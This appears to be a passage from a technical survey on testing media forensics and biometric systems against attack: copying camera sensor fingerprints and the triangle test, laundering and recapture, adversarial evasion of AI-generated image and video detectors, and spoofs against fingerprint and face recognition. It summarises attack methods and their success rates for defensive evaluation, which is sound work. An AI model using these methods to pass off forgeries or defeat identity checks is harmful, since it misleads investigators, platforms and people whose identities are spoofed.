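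Counting only the forgeries that pass makes this attack look completely successful. Plotting the scores shows how to catch some of the forgeries, for instance by adding an upper threshold. The forger could respond by blending the synthetic version with the manipulated one to lower the score, although Böhme and Kirchner knew of no research on this.

Attacks often fail in this way, because the forger optimises for one measurement and disturbs another. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) tested watermark removal and found that only one of 750 outputs removed the mark, preserved the picture well enough and also evaded a detector of the removal. Tests of an attack should therefore include a detector built to recognise that attack.

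### Removing and copying a camera's fingerprint

Each pixel of a camera sensor responds slightly more or less strongly to light than its neighbours, because of small imperfections in manufacturing. This pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity or PRNU, stays the same from picture to picture and serves as a fingerprint of the individual camera. An image Y can be modelled as

Y = (1 + K)X + Θ,

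where X is the light from the scene, K is the fingerprint and Θ is other noise. If a pixel's value in K is 0.01, for example, the pixel records 1% too much light.

To estimate K, an analyst removes the noise from several of the camera's pictures with a filter F. The difference W = I − F(I) is the noise residual of picture I. A weighted average of the residuals gives the estimate:

K̂ = Σ WᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ².

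The analyst then calculates the correlation between the residual of the questioned picture J and the pattern that the fingerprint should have left in it:

ρ = corr(W_J, J·K̂).

If ρ exceeds a threshold, the analyst attributes the picture to the camera. As with face matching, a false attribution counts as a missed detection, although most forensic papers call it a false positive.

Many analysts now use a related score, the peak-to-correlation energy (PCE), which compares the squared correlation at the correct alignment with the average at other alignments. The usual threshold is 60. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, 2025) reports that, in a test on over a million images from 6,896 cameras, this threshold detected 97.6% of true matches and produced one false attribution in 100,000.

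Böhme and Kirchner report an experiment in which forgers replaced one camera's fingerprint with another's. The forgers took 20 completely dark frames and 20 evenly lit ones with a Canon S70. They subtracted the average dark frame from each S70 picture and divided the result by the average lit frame, corrected for the dark one. This removed most of the S70's fingerprint. They then reversed the calculation with the pattern of a Canon S45, which added that camera's fingerprint.

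The removal test used 350 images from each of four devices, plus the S70 images after treatment. The treated images correlated with the S70 fingerprint almost as weakly as images from the other devices did. After the substitution, the S70 images correlated strongly with the S45 fingerprint, as real S45 images do.

The average PSNR was below 30 dB, low compared with the other attacks, but this overstates the visible loss. Dividing by the evenly lit frame corrects sensor defects and can improve a picture, yet any change to the picture lowers the PSNR. More serious limits are the small number of devices and the use of a simple correlation detector that preceded the PCE. The scores of real and fake S45 images also had somewhat different distributions, although an analyst with only a few pictures could hardly use this difference.

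### The triangle test

A forger who never holds the victim's camera has to estimate its fingerprint from published pictures. The forger then adds a scaled copy to another photograph:

J′ = J(1 + αK̂),

where α sets the strength of the copy. The change can be tiny. Geradts (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, simulated 100 such attacks and reached the PCE threshold of 60 at an average PSNR of 59.2 dB, a typical change of about 0.3 brightness levels.

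In 2010 Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, presented a way to detect a copied camera fingerprint. The forger estimates the fingerprint by averaging noise residuals from several pictures, and each residual also contains random noise specific to its picture. Averaging 20 pictures reduces each one's random noise only to roughly a twentieth. The forger adds the remaining noise to the forgery along with the fingerprint, so the forgery resembles each picture used for the estimate more closely than two photographs from the same camera should resemble each other.

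The triangle test measures this excess:

1. The camera's owner takes new pictures, which the forger cannot have used, and the analyst estimates a clean fingerprint K̂ₐ from them.
2. The analyst picks a published picture I that the forger may have used, and measures how strongly I and the suspect picture J′ each correlate with the clean fingerprint.
3. From these two values the analyst predicts the correlation between the residuals of I and J′, assuming that they share only the fingerprint.
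4. The analyst measures the actual correlation and raises an alarm if it exceeds the prediction by more than a set amount.

The three correlations form the sides of the triangle. The prediction is

ĉ = corr(W_I, I·K̂ₐ) × corr(W_J′, J′·K̂ₐ) × μ / q²,

where q is the quality of the clean fingerprint and μ corrects for the content of the two pictures. If the first two correlations are both 0.1, and μ and q are 1, the prediction is 0.01. A measured value of 0.02 would then be twice as high as expected. Whether that is suspicious depends on how much innocent pictures vary, so the analyst calibrates the test on pictures the forger did not use.

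The analyst therefore needs three collections of images. The first provides the clean fingerprint. Fifteen evenly lit pictures were enough for this, and using 100 made almost no difference. The second is for calibration, for which Goljan and colleagues used 669 innocent pictures, though they thought far fewer might be enough. The third must include at least one picture that the forger used, but the analyst doesn't need to know which one, so an owner who has deleted the published pictures may have lost this defence.

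Goljan and colleagues forged six photographs and set the false-alarm rate for each comparison to 0.1%. They also tested a version for owners who have none of the stolen pictures but have two forgeries with the same planted fingerprint. The analyst compares the two forgeries with each other, because both contain the remnants.

| Pictures used to copy the fingerprint | Stolen pictures identified | Detection by comparing two forgeries |
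|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 82–99% |
| 50 | 60–100% | 63–95% |
| 100 | 20–76% | 40–85% |

*Ranges cover the six forged photographs.*

The test weakens as the forger averages more pictures, because each one leaves a smaller remnant. It did worst on a photograph with an overexposed sky. Fully saturated pixels carry no fingerprint, and they made up 27.6% of that picture. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per comparison, an owner who checks 1,000 innocent pictures should expect about one false alarm, so a single alarm in a large archive is weak evidence.

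Pooling many comparisons helps with both problems. When the forger had used 100 of 200 candidate pictures, a pooled test of 40 randomly chosen candidates detected one forgery 99% of the time, compared with 48% for single pictures. *An Improved Statistic for the Pooled Triangle Test against PRNU-Copy Attack* (Barni, Santoyo García and Tondi, 2018) improved the pooled test by counting only unusually high correlations as evidence of copying, whereas the older version also counted unusually low ones. When the forger used 1,000 pictures, the new version detected 95% of small forgeries (1024 by 1024 pixels) and the old one about 8%. But the false-alarm rate was 3%, far too high for a criminal case, and the analyst had all of the forger's source pictures.

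An owner who keeps raw files but publishes only JPEGs has another defence, because JPEG compression discards much of the finest detail and the forger cannot estimate that part of the fingerprint well. In *Fragile Sensor Fingerprint Camera Identification*, Quiring and Kirchner (2015) estimated a fingerprint from 4,648 JPEGs at quality 90. Its correlation with the camera's true fingerprint was 0.48 overall but only 0.05 in the higher frequencies. At quality 100 the higher-frequency correlation was 0.53, so owners who publish at maximum quality lose most of this protection. This defence also works only if the forger claims that the fake is an uncompressed original.

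Simulations by Geradts show how easily an analyst can miscalibrate a triangle test. Geradts used a different formula from the 2010 test and separated forgeries from innocent images almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. But a conventional cut-off of three standard deviations flagged 13% of innocent images, when it would have flagged about 0.1% if the scores had followed a normal distribution. The high AUC is also less reassuring because the simulated forger used only ten pictures and the sensors were artificial, with 128 by 128 pixels.

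None of these results covers a forger who trains a neural network to transfer a camera's traces. Geradts points out that such networks do not add an explicit average of stolen residuals, so the link that the triangle test measures is weaker. He considers developing an explainable detector for these forgeries an open problem.

### Phones that share a fingerprint

Newer phones can cause false matches even when nobody has tampered with the pictures. They merge several exposures, remove noise and sharpen the result, and this processing can leave the same pattern in pictures from every phone of a given model. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues found such a pattern in the international versions of four Samsung phones, from the Galaxy S9 to the S10+, where most comparisons between different phones exceeded the threshold of 60. In the mid-range A53 to A56 models, most comparisons scored above 10,000, whether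 or not the pictures came from the same phone.

For one S10, the researchers avoided the problem by estimating the fingerprint from raw files. At the usual threshold, they found no false attributions and detected 94% of true matches. Most of the missed matches were HDR pictures, for which the phone combines several frames and shifts parts of them by a few pixels. But this method requires the analyst to have the phone and take raw pictures with it, which the mid-range models do not allow.

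Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tested 30 recent phones, comparing each only with phones of the same model and software version. For the iPhone 17 Pro Max with iOS 26.1, a false-attribution rate of 5% required a threshold of 1,527, which found only 11.2% of true matches. When they subtracted each picture's average score against the other phones in its group, the figure rose to 93.8%, so the individual fingerprint was still present under the shared pattern. Google and Samsung phones gained less, and their best result was 77.5%.

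The corrected score is not ready for use in court, because no group had more than six phones, the method assumes that the true phone is among the candidates, and a 5% false-attribution rate is much too high. A tester should therefore measure false attributions between phones of the same model before simulating any attack. If they are common, a forger can buy the same model as the victim's, and an innocent owner may be linked to a picture even without forgery.

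### Laundering and recapture

Laundering works because strong recompression rounds away faint differences between pixels, and many forensic tests fail on low-quality pictures. Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels and moves the sensor fingerprint out of alignment. The basic correlation test assumes that nobody has scaled or cropped the picture, so an analyst must first work out and reverse any such change. Böhme and Kirchner note, however, that inconsistent lighting may be detectable even in a scan of a newspaper photograph.

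In recapture, the forger displays or prints the finished fake and photographs it. The new file has a genuine colour pattern and sensor fingerprint and an ordinary compression history, because it is a real photograph of a screen or a sheet of paper. Böhme and Kirchner call this a blind spot of their theory, which treats every unprocessed camera image as authentic. A forger who can borrow the victim's camera could use it for the recapture, and the triangle test would not detect this because the forger copied no fingerprint.

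Goljan and colleagues considered recapturing a suspect picture, by photographing it from a screen or print, as part of a defence. They found that recapture would change the fine detail, colours and contrast, and that the grid of the display would interfere with the grid of the sensor. An analyst could look for these differences as signs of recapture.

Laundering can get a file past a test for editing, but it leaves traces that show the file is not an untouched original. A recompressed file shows JPEG gaps, a resized one shows periodic correlations, and either may have a quantisation table or image size that the claimed camera never produces. If the forger copies the camera's table, a second compression may still leave marks of the first. These signs are not evidence against a picture presented as an ordinary shared copy.

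Testers should report separate results for files presented as originals and for ordinary shared copies, because a detector might be useful to an insurer who can demand the original file, yet nearly useless to a newsroom that has only a compressed copy.

### Edits that re-render the whole picture

Generative editing tools can remove forensic traces from a picture as a side effect. In a traditional forgery, the pixels outside the edited area keep their original noise, and the analyst looks for an area where the noise differs. Many AI editors compress the whole picture into a compact code, change part of the code and decode all of it. This re-renders every pixel and removes the contrast in noise between edited and unedited areas (Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos, 2026, *DiffusionPrint*). Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *TGIF2*, found that retraining on such pictures helped tools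 that locate edits, but the tools partly learned to look for objects and did less well when the edited areas were random shapes.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, traced 97% of the change in the background's frequencies to the encoding and decoding alone. A forger can undo that change by pasting the original background around the edited area, and some editing programs already do this automatically. The background then regains its camera fingerprint, so a test of the whole picture may attribute the picture to the right camera and miss the edit. Tools that compare areas become useful again, but they may have only a small edited area to examine. The median edited area in Nebioglu and colleagues' benchmark covered about 4% of the picture.

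For pictures without a restored background, Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos look for traces of the generator instead of the camera. They train a network to ignore the effects of re-rendering on real content and to recognise features shared by generated areas. Adding this signal to existing localisation tools improved their results by up to 28%.

Ordinary processing may soon have similar effects. Mareen and colleagues found that AI upscaling, which many people use just to sharpen a picture, significantly weakened forensic traces. JPEG AI, a compression standard based on neural networks, can cause detectors to miss fakes and to flag authentic photographs. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) reports that it reduced the performance of leading detectors and left marks resembling those of generated or spliced images. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) proposes ways to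 recognise the format and distinguish its output from generated images, but its cue for detecting the compression works best when the compression is strong.

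## Testing detectors of AI-generated images and video

Detectors of fully generated images look for marks left by the generator, because these images have no pasted object to compare with an untouched background. An attacker can hide those marks by post-processing the finished image, or prevent them by changing the generator itself (an integrated attack). After an integrated attack, testers have no unattacked image to measure distortion against.

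### What the detectors measure

Many generators enlarge a coarse image step by step, which leaves regular patterns among neighbouring pixels. Convolutional networks can learn to recognise these patterns. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a well-known detector of this type. Wang and colleagues had trained it on 720,000 images, half real and half from a single generator, ProGAN, and it also recognised images from ten other generators. To evade the detector, an attacker has to lower the network's score for a fake image.

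Other detectors use features from a large pretrained model, most often CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. CLIP turns an image x into a list of numbers e(x), and the detector computes a weighted sum of them:

s(x) = w · e(x) + b.

The designers train only the weights w and the constant b. An attacker has to change the image so that e(x) moves against the direction of w until the score falls below the threshold. Many detectors share the same version of CLIP, so a change that fools one of them may also fool the others.

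Reconstruction-based detectors measure how well a generator's own components can reproduce a picture. Generators such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed code instead of pixels. An autoencoder translates between the two: its encoder E turns a picture into a code, and its decoder D turns a code into a picture. The detector sends the suspect picture through both and measures the error

Δ(x) = d(x, D(E(x))),

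where d is usually LPIPS, a measure of visual difference computed by a neural network. A generated picture has already come out of the decoder, so it tends to survive the round trip well, while a photograph loses more detail. A low error therefore indicates a fake, and the attacker has to raise it. This design needs no training, and its owner can cover a new generator by adding that generator's autoencoder and using the lowest error.

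### The attacks of 2020

In 2020, the detector built by Wang and colleagues kept an AUC above 0.94 on compressed or blurred images. Carlini and Farid showed that this robustness was weak evidence of security against deliberate attacks. They first searched for the smallest number of pixels to change, by one brightness level each. Changing 1% of the pixels made half of the fakes pass as real, and changing less than 11% worked for nearly all of them. Making real photographs look fake was harder, and required changing just under 7% of the pixels to succeed on half of them.

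The table lists their other four attacks. For the last one, they trained a simpler detector as a surrogate. The surrogate's AUC was only 0.85, but changes computed on it still worked against the better detector.

| Attack | Access to the detector | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change each pixel value by at most one level | Full | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| Cover 1% of the picture with a visible patch, the same for every picture | Full | 0.97 | 0.09 |
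| Change some of the generator's inputs, in the same way for every picture | Full | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Add changes computed on a surrogate | None | 0.96 | 0.22 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that an attacked fake usually scores as more authentic than a real photograph. The defender can't solve this by reversing the detector's output, because unattacked fakes would then pass as real.

These results concern a detector trained on one early generator, and both generators and detectors have changed considerably since. Newer detectors could plausibly have been harder to attack, either because they use CLIP features, which depend less on single pixels, or because they rely on reconstruction and have no trained classifier.

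### Raising the reconstruction error

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer tested the second claim in August 2026, in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. An autoencoder is itself a neural network, so an attacker can compute gradients through it. Their two attacks look for a small change η that maximises one of these quantities:

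- latent attack: ‖E(x) − E(x + η)‖₂
- pixel attack: LPIPS(x + η, D(E(x + η)))

The latent attack pushes the picture's code as far as possible from its original value, because the decoder is expected to handle an unusual code badly. The pixel attack increases the reconstruction error directly. Both take 20 gradient steps and keep every pixel within the distortion budget.

The test used 300 generated pictures, from Midjourney 5, Flux.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 100 real photographs. Only the generated pictures were attacked. All three detectors rely on reconstruction error. AEROBLADE uses it directly, HFI subtracts the error of a blurred copy so that simple backgrounds count for less, and RDD also compares with a rotated copy. RDD resisted the attacks best, but changes of a few brightness levels were generally enough to defeat all three.

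The pixel attack was stronger than the latent attack and also more visible. At three levels, it changed the Midjourney pictures by 0.38 on the LPIPS scale, compared with 0.24 for the latent attack.

An attacker who uses an open generator already has its autoencoder, and so has full knowledge of the important part of the detector. Changes computed on one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used a different one, so a defender gains little by keeping the choice of autoencoder secret. Light JPEG compression, at quality 90, helped the detectors slightly by disturbing the attack. Stronger compression hurt them more than it helped, because it also made generated and real pictures harder to tell apart.

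The full version of RDD includes a second score, which measures how well the generator's diffusion model can remove noise from the picture's code. This score became more reliable as the attack grew stronger, because the attack pushed the code away from anything the model had learned. It helped considerably against the latent attack and less against the pixel attack. However, neither attack was designed to defeat the second score, and an attacker who knew about it could try to fool both scores. The experiment covered only 100 Midjourney pictures.

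"Inherently vulnerable" fairly describes detectors that rely only on the autoencoder's error. Demchenko and colleagues did not test detectors that train a classifier on reconstruction errors, and they expect that their attacks may not carry over to ordinary classifiers.

### One attack against several designs

For the *RAID* benchmark, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked seven trained detectors, some built on convolutional networks and some on CLIP, and released 216,000 attacked images. They altered real images as well as fakes, so an AUC of zero here means that the attack made the detector rate every real image as more likely to be fake than any of the fakes.

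Attacks with full access to the detectors and a budget of 16 brightness levels reduced every detector's AUC to 0.05 or less. Attacks computed on a single detector transferred mainly within its family. Those made for a CLIP-based detector cut the AUC of the other CLIP-based detectors to 0.20 or below, but left two convolutional detectors at 0.93 or above. An unusual architecture gave little protection against a change optimised on six detectors at once, which reduced the AUC of the seventh to between 0.02 and 0.36.

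They then tried the finished images on five recent detectors that had played no part in making them.

| Detector | AUC without attack | AUC under attack (16 levels) |
|---|---|---|
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| D3 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Random noise within the same budgets reduced the AUC of the original seven detectors by an average of 10–16%, compared with 65–87% for the attack. However, sixteen levels is a large budget, and Eddoubi and colleagues do not call the changes imperceptible. They recommend using the benchmark to reject insecure detectors quickly, not to prove that a detector is secure.

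### Changing the generator

*An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection* (Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack that modifies the image generator. The attacker trains a surrogate detector on top of a pretrained vision model, then adjusts the generator's weights until its images pass the surrogate and still match a text prompt. The attacker never queries or otherwise uses the target detector. The attack changes the content of the image rather than adding noise. In one example, a face with added lipstick got past a detector that had caught the original.

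All eight detectors in that study performed worse under the attack. The performance of detectors based on frequency patterns declined most. Detectors built on pretrained models were more resilient, especially if their model was trained on more data than the attacker's model.

Altering finished pictures requires a new calculation for each one, although Carlini and Farid needed less than a tenth of a second per picture with full access. Changing the generator requires training before the first picture, but each picture then takes no more computation than usual. It also requires a generator whose weights the attacker can edit. Abdullah and colleagues counted over 3,000 user-modified versions of Stable Diffusion online, so neither editable models nor the skills to modify them are rare. Changing the generator suits an attacker who needs many new pictures, such as a thousand plausible profile photographs,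 but is of little use for getting a particular existing picture past a detector.

Carlini and Farid point out an even easier method for an attacker who needs only one fake profile photograph, which is to keep uploading different faces until one passes. If the detector catches 90% of fakes, this takes about ten attempts on average.

### Seven newer detectors under the same attack

In *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 on the images from Abdullah's attack. The table compares the results with published accuracy figures for ordinary images.

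| Detector | Published accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| D3 | 86.7% | 81.9% |
| SPAI | – | 66.0% |
| CO-SPY | – | 61.8% |
| Upsampling | 95.2% | 54.8% |
| ManifoldBias | 83.9% | 50.0% |
| FIRE | 100% | 50.0% |
| Directionality | 98.9% | 48.7% |

The two columns behind these losses come from different image collections. FIRE's 100%, for instance, is for pictures based on ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects and animals, whereas the attacked pictures are faces from a generator called StyleCLIP. Part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar generator. For D3, the best of the seven, the researchers also tested unattacked StyleCLIP pictures, and its accuracy was 80.8%, slightly lower than the 81.9% under attack. The attack therefore explains little or none of D3's loss on this set. Without the same comparison for the other six, we cannot tell how much of their loss it explains.

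The proposed remedy adds three kinds of evidence to a detector. It shuffles and rotates patches of the picture so that the content matters less, extracts the picture's noise, and computes the kurtosis of the frequency values, a measure of how often extreme values occur. Shahjahan and colleagues argue that the attack changes averages and variances but leaves kurtosis largely unchanged. With these additions, D3's accuracy on the attacked pictures rose from 81.9% to 97.15%. An older frequency-based detector had lost 88% of its recall (the share of fakes it catches) in the worst case, but lost 10% with the new statistics.

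The training set for the improved D3 included ordinary StyleCLIP pictures, while the original D3 used its published weights, so some of the gain may come from training on that generator's output. Versions that used only simpler statistics reached 79–85%, which suggests that kurtosis does contribute. On the noise-based images in RAID the gain was small, with average precision rising from 0.857 to 0.873. In a preliminary test, the researchers tried to imitate the kurtosis of real pictures, and the recall of their improved frequency-based detector fell by about 30%. The test covered only one detector, but it was the only one in the study in which the attacker knew about the remedy.

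They also had trouble reproducing some of the 2024 results. For one detector and surrogate, they measured a 27% loss in recall, whereas Abdullah and colleagues had reported 76%. For another detector, they measured larger losses than the published ones.

### Failure on a new generator

RAID shows how the two causes of failure can be separated, using the detector that Carlini and Farid attacked. The original version had an AUC of 0.46, about the same as guessing, on unattacked pictures from four newer generators. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained it on pictures from those generators, and its AUC rose to 0.99. Under a full-access attack, the retrained version's AUC fell to 0.00, so retraining had fixed the failure on new generators without making the detector any more secure.

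To separate the effect of an attack from the effect of a new generator, a tester needs three sets of images: unattacked images from a generator represented in the detector's training data, unattacked images from a new generator, and attacked versions of the new generator's images. The drop in detector performance from the first set to the second measures the effect of the new generator, and any further drop on the third measures the effect of the attack. If the attacker changes the generator itself, the second set should come from the unchanged generator, using the same prompts.

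New generators can make detectors much less effective even without a deliberate attack. Abdullah and colleagues tested their eight detectors on 16 user-modified versions of Stable Diffusion whose makers had not tried to evade detection. The worst detector lost an average of 54% of its recall. Retraining will usually help once the defender has examples, but the wait for them matters more to a social network than to an archive. Carlini and Farid note that a post on Twitter gets most of its attention within minutes, so a forger may need to fool the detector for only a few hours.

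### What platforms do to the attack and the trace

Social networks shrink and recompress pictures, which can damage both an attack and the traces that the detector needs. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, measured both effects on four detectors. They simulated ordinary platform processing by shrinking pictures to 75% and saving them at JPEG quality 50. Their heavy setting combined blur, added noise, shrinking to half size and JPEG quality 20. All attacks were limited to changes of at most eight brightness levels, and none used the target detector's internals.

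| Attack | AUC, no processing | AUC, ordinary processing | AUC, heavy processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Computed on one surrogate | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| One pattern for all pictures | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Computed on several surrogates | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Several surrogates, with random resizing during the attack | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

*Averages over the four detectors.*

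Heavy processing raised the AUC under the several-surrogate attack to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Even without an attacker, the same processing cut the detectors' AUC to 0.67, so a platform cannot rely on recompression as a defence. An attacker can also prepare for processing by applying random resizing at each step of the calculation, which favours changes that survive resizing. This attack remained almost fully effective after ordinary processing (bottom row).

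The effect of compression on an attack also depends on the type of detector. Eddoubi and colleagues saved attacked images at JPEG quality 75, though they had not designed the attacks to survive compression. The attack on CLIP-based detectors lost much of its strength, while the attack on most of the convolutional detectors changed little.

Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, built the whole chain of resizing, compression and screenshots into the attack and confined the changes to a strip covering 22% of the picture's height, roughly where a meme has its caption. One CLIP-based detector's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.705, and the share of fakes it missed rose from 5.5% to 78%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the paper also reports an AUC of 0.938 and 36% missed fakes for what seems to be the same kind of attack. The real pictures also came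 from an old collection of small images, so the detector may have learned to recognise that collection.

### Commercial services

Companies do not publish the internals of their detectors, so outsiders have to rely on transfer or queries to attack them. Mavali and colleagues computed changes on their four academic detectors and submitted 200 pictures to HIVE, a widely used commercial service. With pixel changes of up to eight levels, HIVE's AUC fell from 0.989 to 0.766, and the share of fakes it caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 99% to 30%. The company confirmed the findings.

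On one of the two image collections, HIVE caught 72% of the fakes at a budget of four levels and 82% at eight. The researchers suggest that strong noise can resemble a sign of AI generation. An attack's success should never fall with a larger budget, so the higher figure suggests that the attack was weak. The larger budget did increase false alarms, with HIVE recognising only 69% of the collection's real pictures as real.

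Eddoubi and colleagues ran a smaller test with 50 pairs of generated images, one attacked and one unattacked in each pair. Sightengine, another commercial service, detected 66% of the unattacked fakes and none of the attacked ones. HIVE's detection rate fell from 60% to 44% under attack. HIVE had caught nearly all unattacked fakes in the other study, but the images in this one were small crops, and their makers had matched the fakes' file format and compression to those of real images. A buyer should therefore measure a service's accuracy on the kind of files it will receive before simulating any attack.

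### Video, and real footage that looks fake

Video detectors also perform poorly on unfamiliar material. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *CivicBench*, collected 10,800 clips of invented politicians from eight open generators and 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests. Without any attack, published detectors had AUCs between 0.448 and 0.781. At thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detectors flagged 10.6–15.1% of the real political clips. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) found that detectors differed widely in accuracy on generators absent from their training data, ranging from 56% to 97% on clips from FastWan2.2. The paper's tests of "robustness against attacks" consist of random masking, cropping and dropped frames, so they measure robustness rather than security.

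CivicBench includes deliberate attacks that hide a fake or make a detector flag a real clip. Changing each pixel by one brightness level hid nearly every generated clip from the detectors that were not built to resist attacks. Changes of the same size made four of these detectors flag nearly every attacked real clip. Two detectors designed to resist attacks did better, but when pixels changed by two levels, they still caught at most 29% of the fakes.

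Cakiroglu and colleagues explain these results by comparing a clip's margin, which is the distance of its score from the threshold, with an attack's reach, which is how far the attack can move the score. Reach grows almost in proportion to the attack's budget. If a fake scores 6 points above the threshold and a one-level attack lowers its score by 2, the clip should therefore stay flagged up to a budget of about three levels. They used a single test at one level to predict the share of clips that would change label at four levels, and were accurate to within 11 percentage points.

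By this calculation, the typical fake evaded STREAM, a published detector, with a change of 0.08 levels, less than the smallest possible change to a pixel. For detectors built on a model already trained on attacked images, the figure was 5.3 to 8.4 levels. One of these, the researchers' own Tau-Anchor, still flagged 67% of the fakes at two levels, and its false alarm rate under framing rose only from 8% to 14%. The true limits may be lower, since a better attack could succeed with smaller changes.

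Some video detectors read motion vectors, which record where each block of pixels came from in the previous frame. Small pixel changes can alter these vectors because the best match for a block is usually only slightly better than the next best, by a median of 0.15 to 0.34 brightness levels. Only 5–11% of blocks are guaranteed to keep their vector under a one-level change. These detectors can still seem safe because an attacker cannot compute gradients through the process that chooses the vectors. To avoid being misled by these masked gradients, the researchers attacked the detectors with a search that ran the actual video encoder.

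## Testing biometric recognition

A biometric system runs several components in sequence, and an attack can succeed even if most of them work as designed. Suppose a customer opens a bank account from home with a selfie. The phone's camera takes the picture, and a spoof detector checks whether it shows a live face. A feature extractor, usually a neural network, turns the face into a list of numbers called a template. The matcher compares this template with a stored one made from the photograph in the customer's identity document, and the bank accepts the customer if the two are similar enough.

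An attacker can target every step of biometric recognition. The simplest attack is to show the camera a mask or a printed photograph, which may pass for a face. Someone who controls the phone can bypass the camera or tamper with the software that extracts the features. If the system reveals its similarity scores, an attacker can use them to improve a fake step by step, a method known as hill climbing. Attackers can also target the stored template, either at enrolment or by gradually poisoning it while the system is in use. An attacker who can alter the final decision can change "reject" to "accept" without using a fake.

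| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Component that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation: a fake trait shown to the sensor | The space in front of the sensor | Spoof detector |
| Injection: false data fed in behind the sensor | The user's device, or its connection to the service | The check that the data came from a real sensor |
| Morph: an identity photograph that matches two people | The right to submit one's own photograph | The check of the photograph at enrolment |
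| Adversarial change to a face, fingerprint or voice | A way to deliver the altered signal, and usually a copy of the target or a surrogate | Feature extractor, in the matcher or the spoof detector |

### Error rates for one component and for the whole system

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing spoof detectors, defines two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector misses, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real users that it rejects. The standard requires a separate APCER for each kind of fake, since a detector can have a good average while missing every fake of one kind.

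A third measure covers the whole system. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attacks that get past both the spoof detector and the matcher:

IAPAR = APCER × m,

where m is the share of undetected fakes that the matcher accepts.

For example, a spoof detector might miss 5% of fakes and reject 1% of genuine users. The matcher behind it might accept 98% of genuine users, 0.1% of ordinary impostors, who show their own faces, and 90% of the fakes that reach it.

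| Who is at the camera | Passes the spoof detector | Passes the matcher | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Impostor with own face | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Impostor with a fake of the user's face | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

Both components are good by ordinary standards, yet the system accepts fakes about 45 times as often as it accepts ordinary impostors. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would have a 21% chance of succeeding at least once. A more accurate matcher would not necessarily help, and might accept more fakes, because it would be better at recognising the user in a poor likeness.

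The result also depends on which fake the attacker chooses. An average APCER of 5% over ten kinds of fake could come from nine kinds at 1% and one at 41%. An attacker who discovers the tenth kind has a 37% chance (0.41 × 0.9) of getting through the whole system on the first attempt.

### Fingerprints in LivDet2025

The Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition, or LivDet, has tested fingerprint spoof detectors since 2009. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) describes the ninth edition, which supplied no training data so that participants could not tune their programs to the competition. The main test used 3,500 images of real fingers and about 9,300 images of fakes from two optical scanners. Three teams entered complete systems: the university team UNIFESP and the companies Dermalog and JIIOV.

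| System | Real fingers rejected by the spoof detector (BPCER) | Fakes missed by the spoof detector (APCER) | Genuine users rejected by the whole system | Fakes accepted by the whole system (IAPAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 7.5% | 16.4% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Dermalog | 1.0% | 96.2% | 18.8% | 50.7% |
| JIIOV | 1.3% | 27.3% | 19.2% | 16.5% |

UNIFESP's system was the most secure of the three only because it rejected almost everyone. Its overall accuracy was still 79.9%, because only a fifth of the comparisons involved genuine users.

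The matchers accepted at most 0.3% of ordinary impostors. JIIOV's system accepted only 0.11% of them, but it accepted fakes 150 times as often. A buyer who saw only the false match rate would miss this weakness.

In the competition's main test, Dermalog's entry missed 98% of fakes made with the finger owner's cooperation, but in a separate test of just the spoof detector, it missed only 1–3%. Orrù and colleagues do not explain the difference. They warn that calibration alone can make an accurate detector unusable, and the competition used a fixed threshold of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

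### Faces in good and bad light

The 2023 NIST test of 82 passive spoof detectors is still an important public comparison for faces. ID R&D, one of the companies tested, had a miss rate near zero for the most common attacks, printed photographs and replays, according to Biometric Update. The company's chief executive cautioned that the results applied to the top performers. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that combining several detectors improved performance further. A combination that rejects a face whenever any one detector flags it catches more fakes but also rejects more real users.

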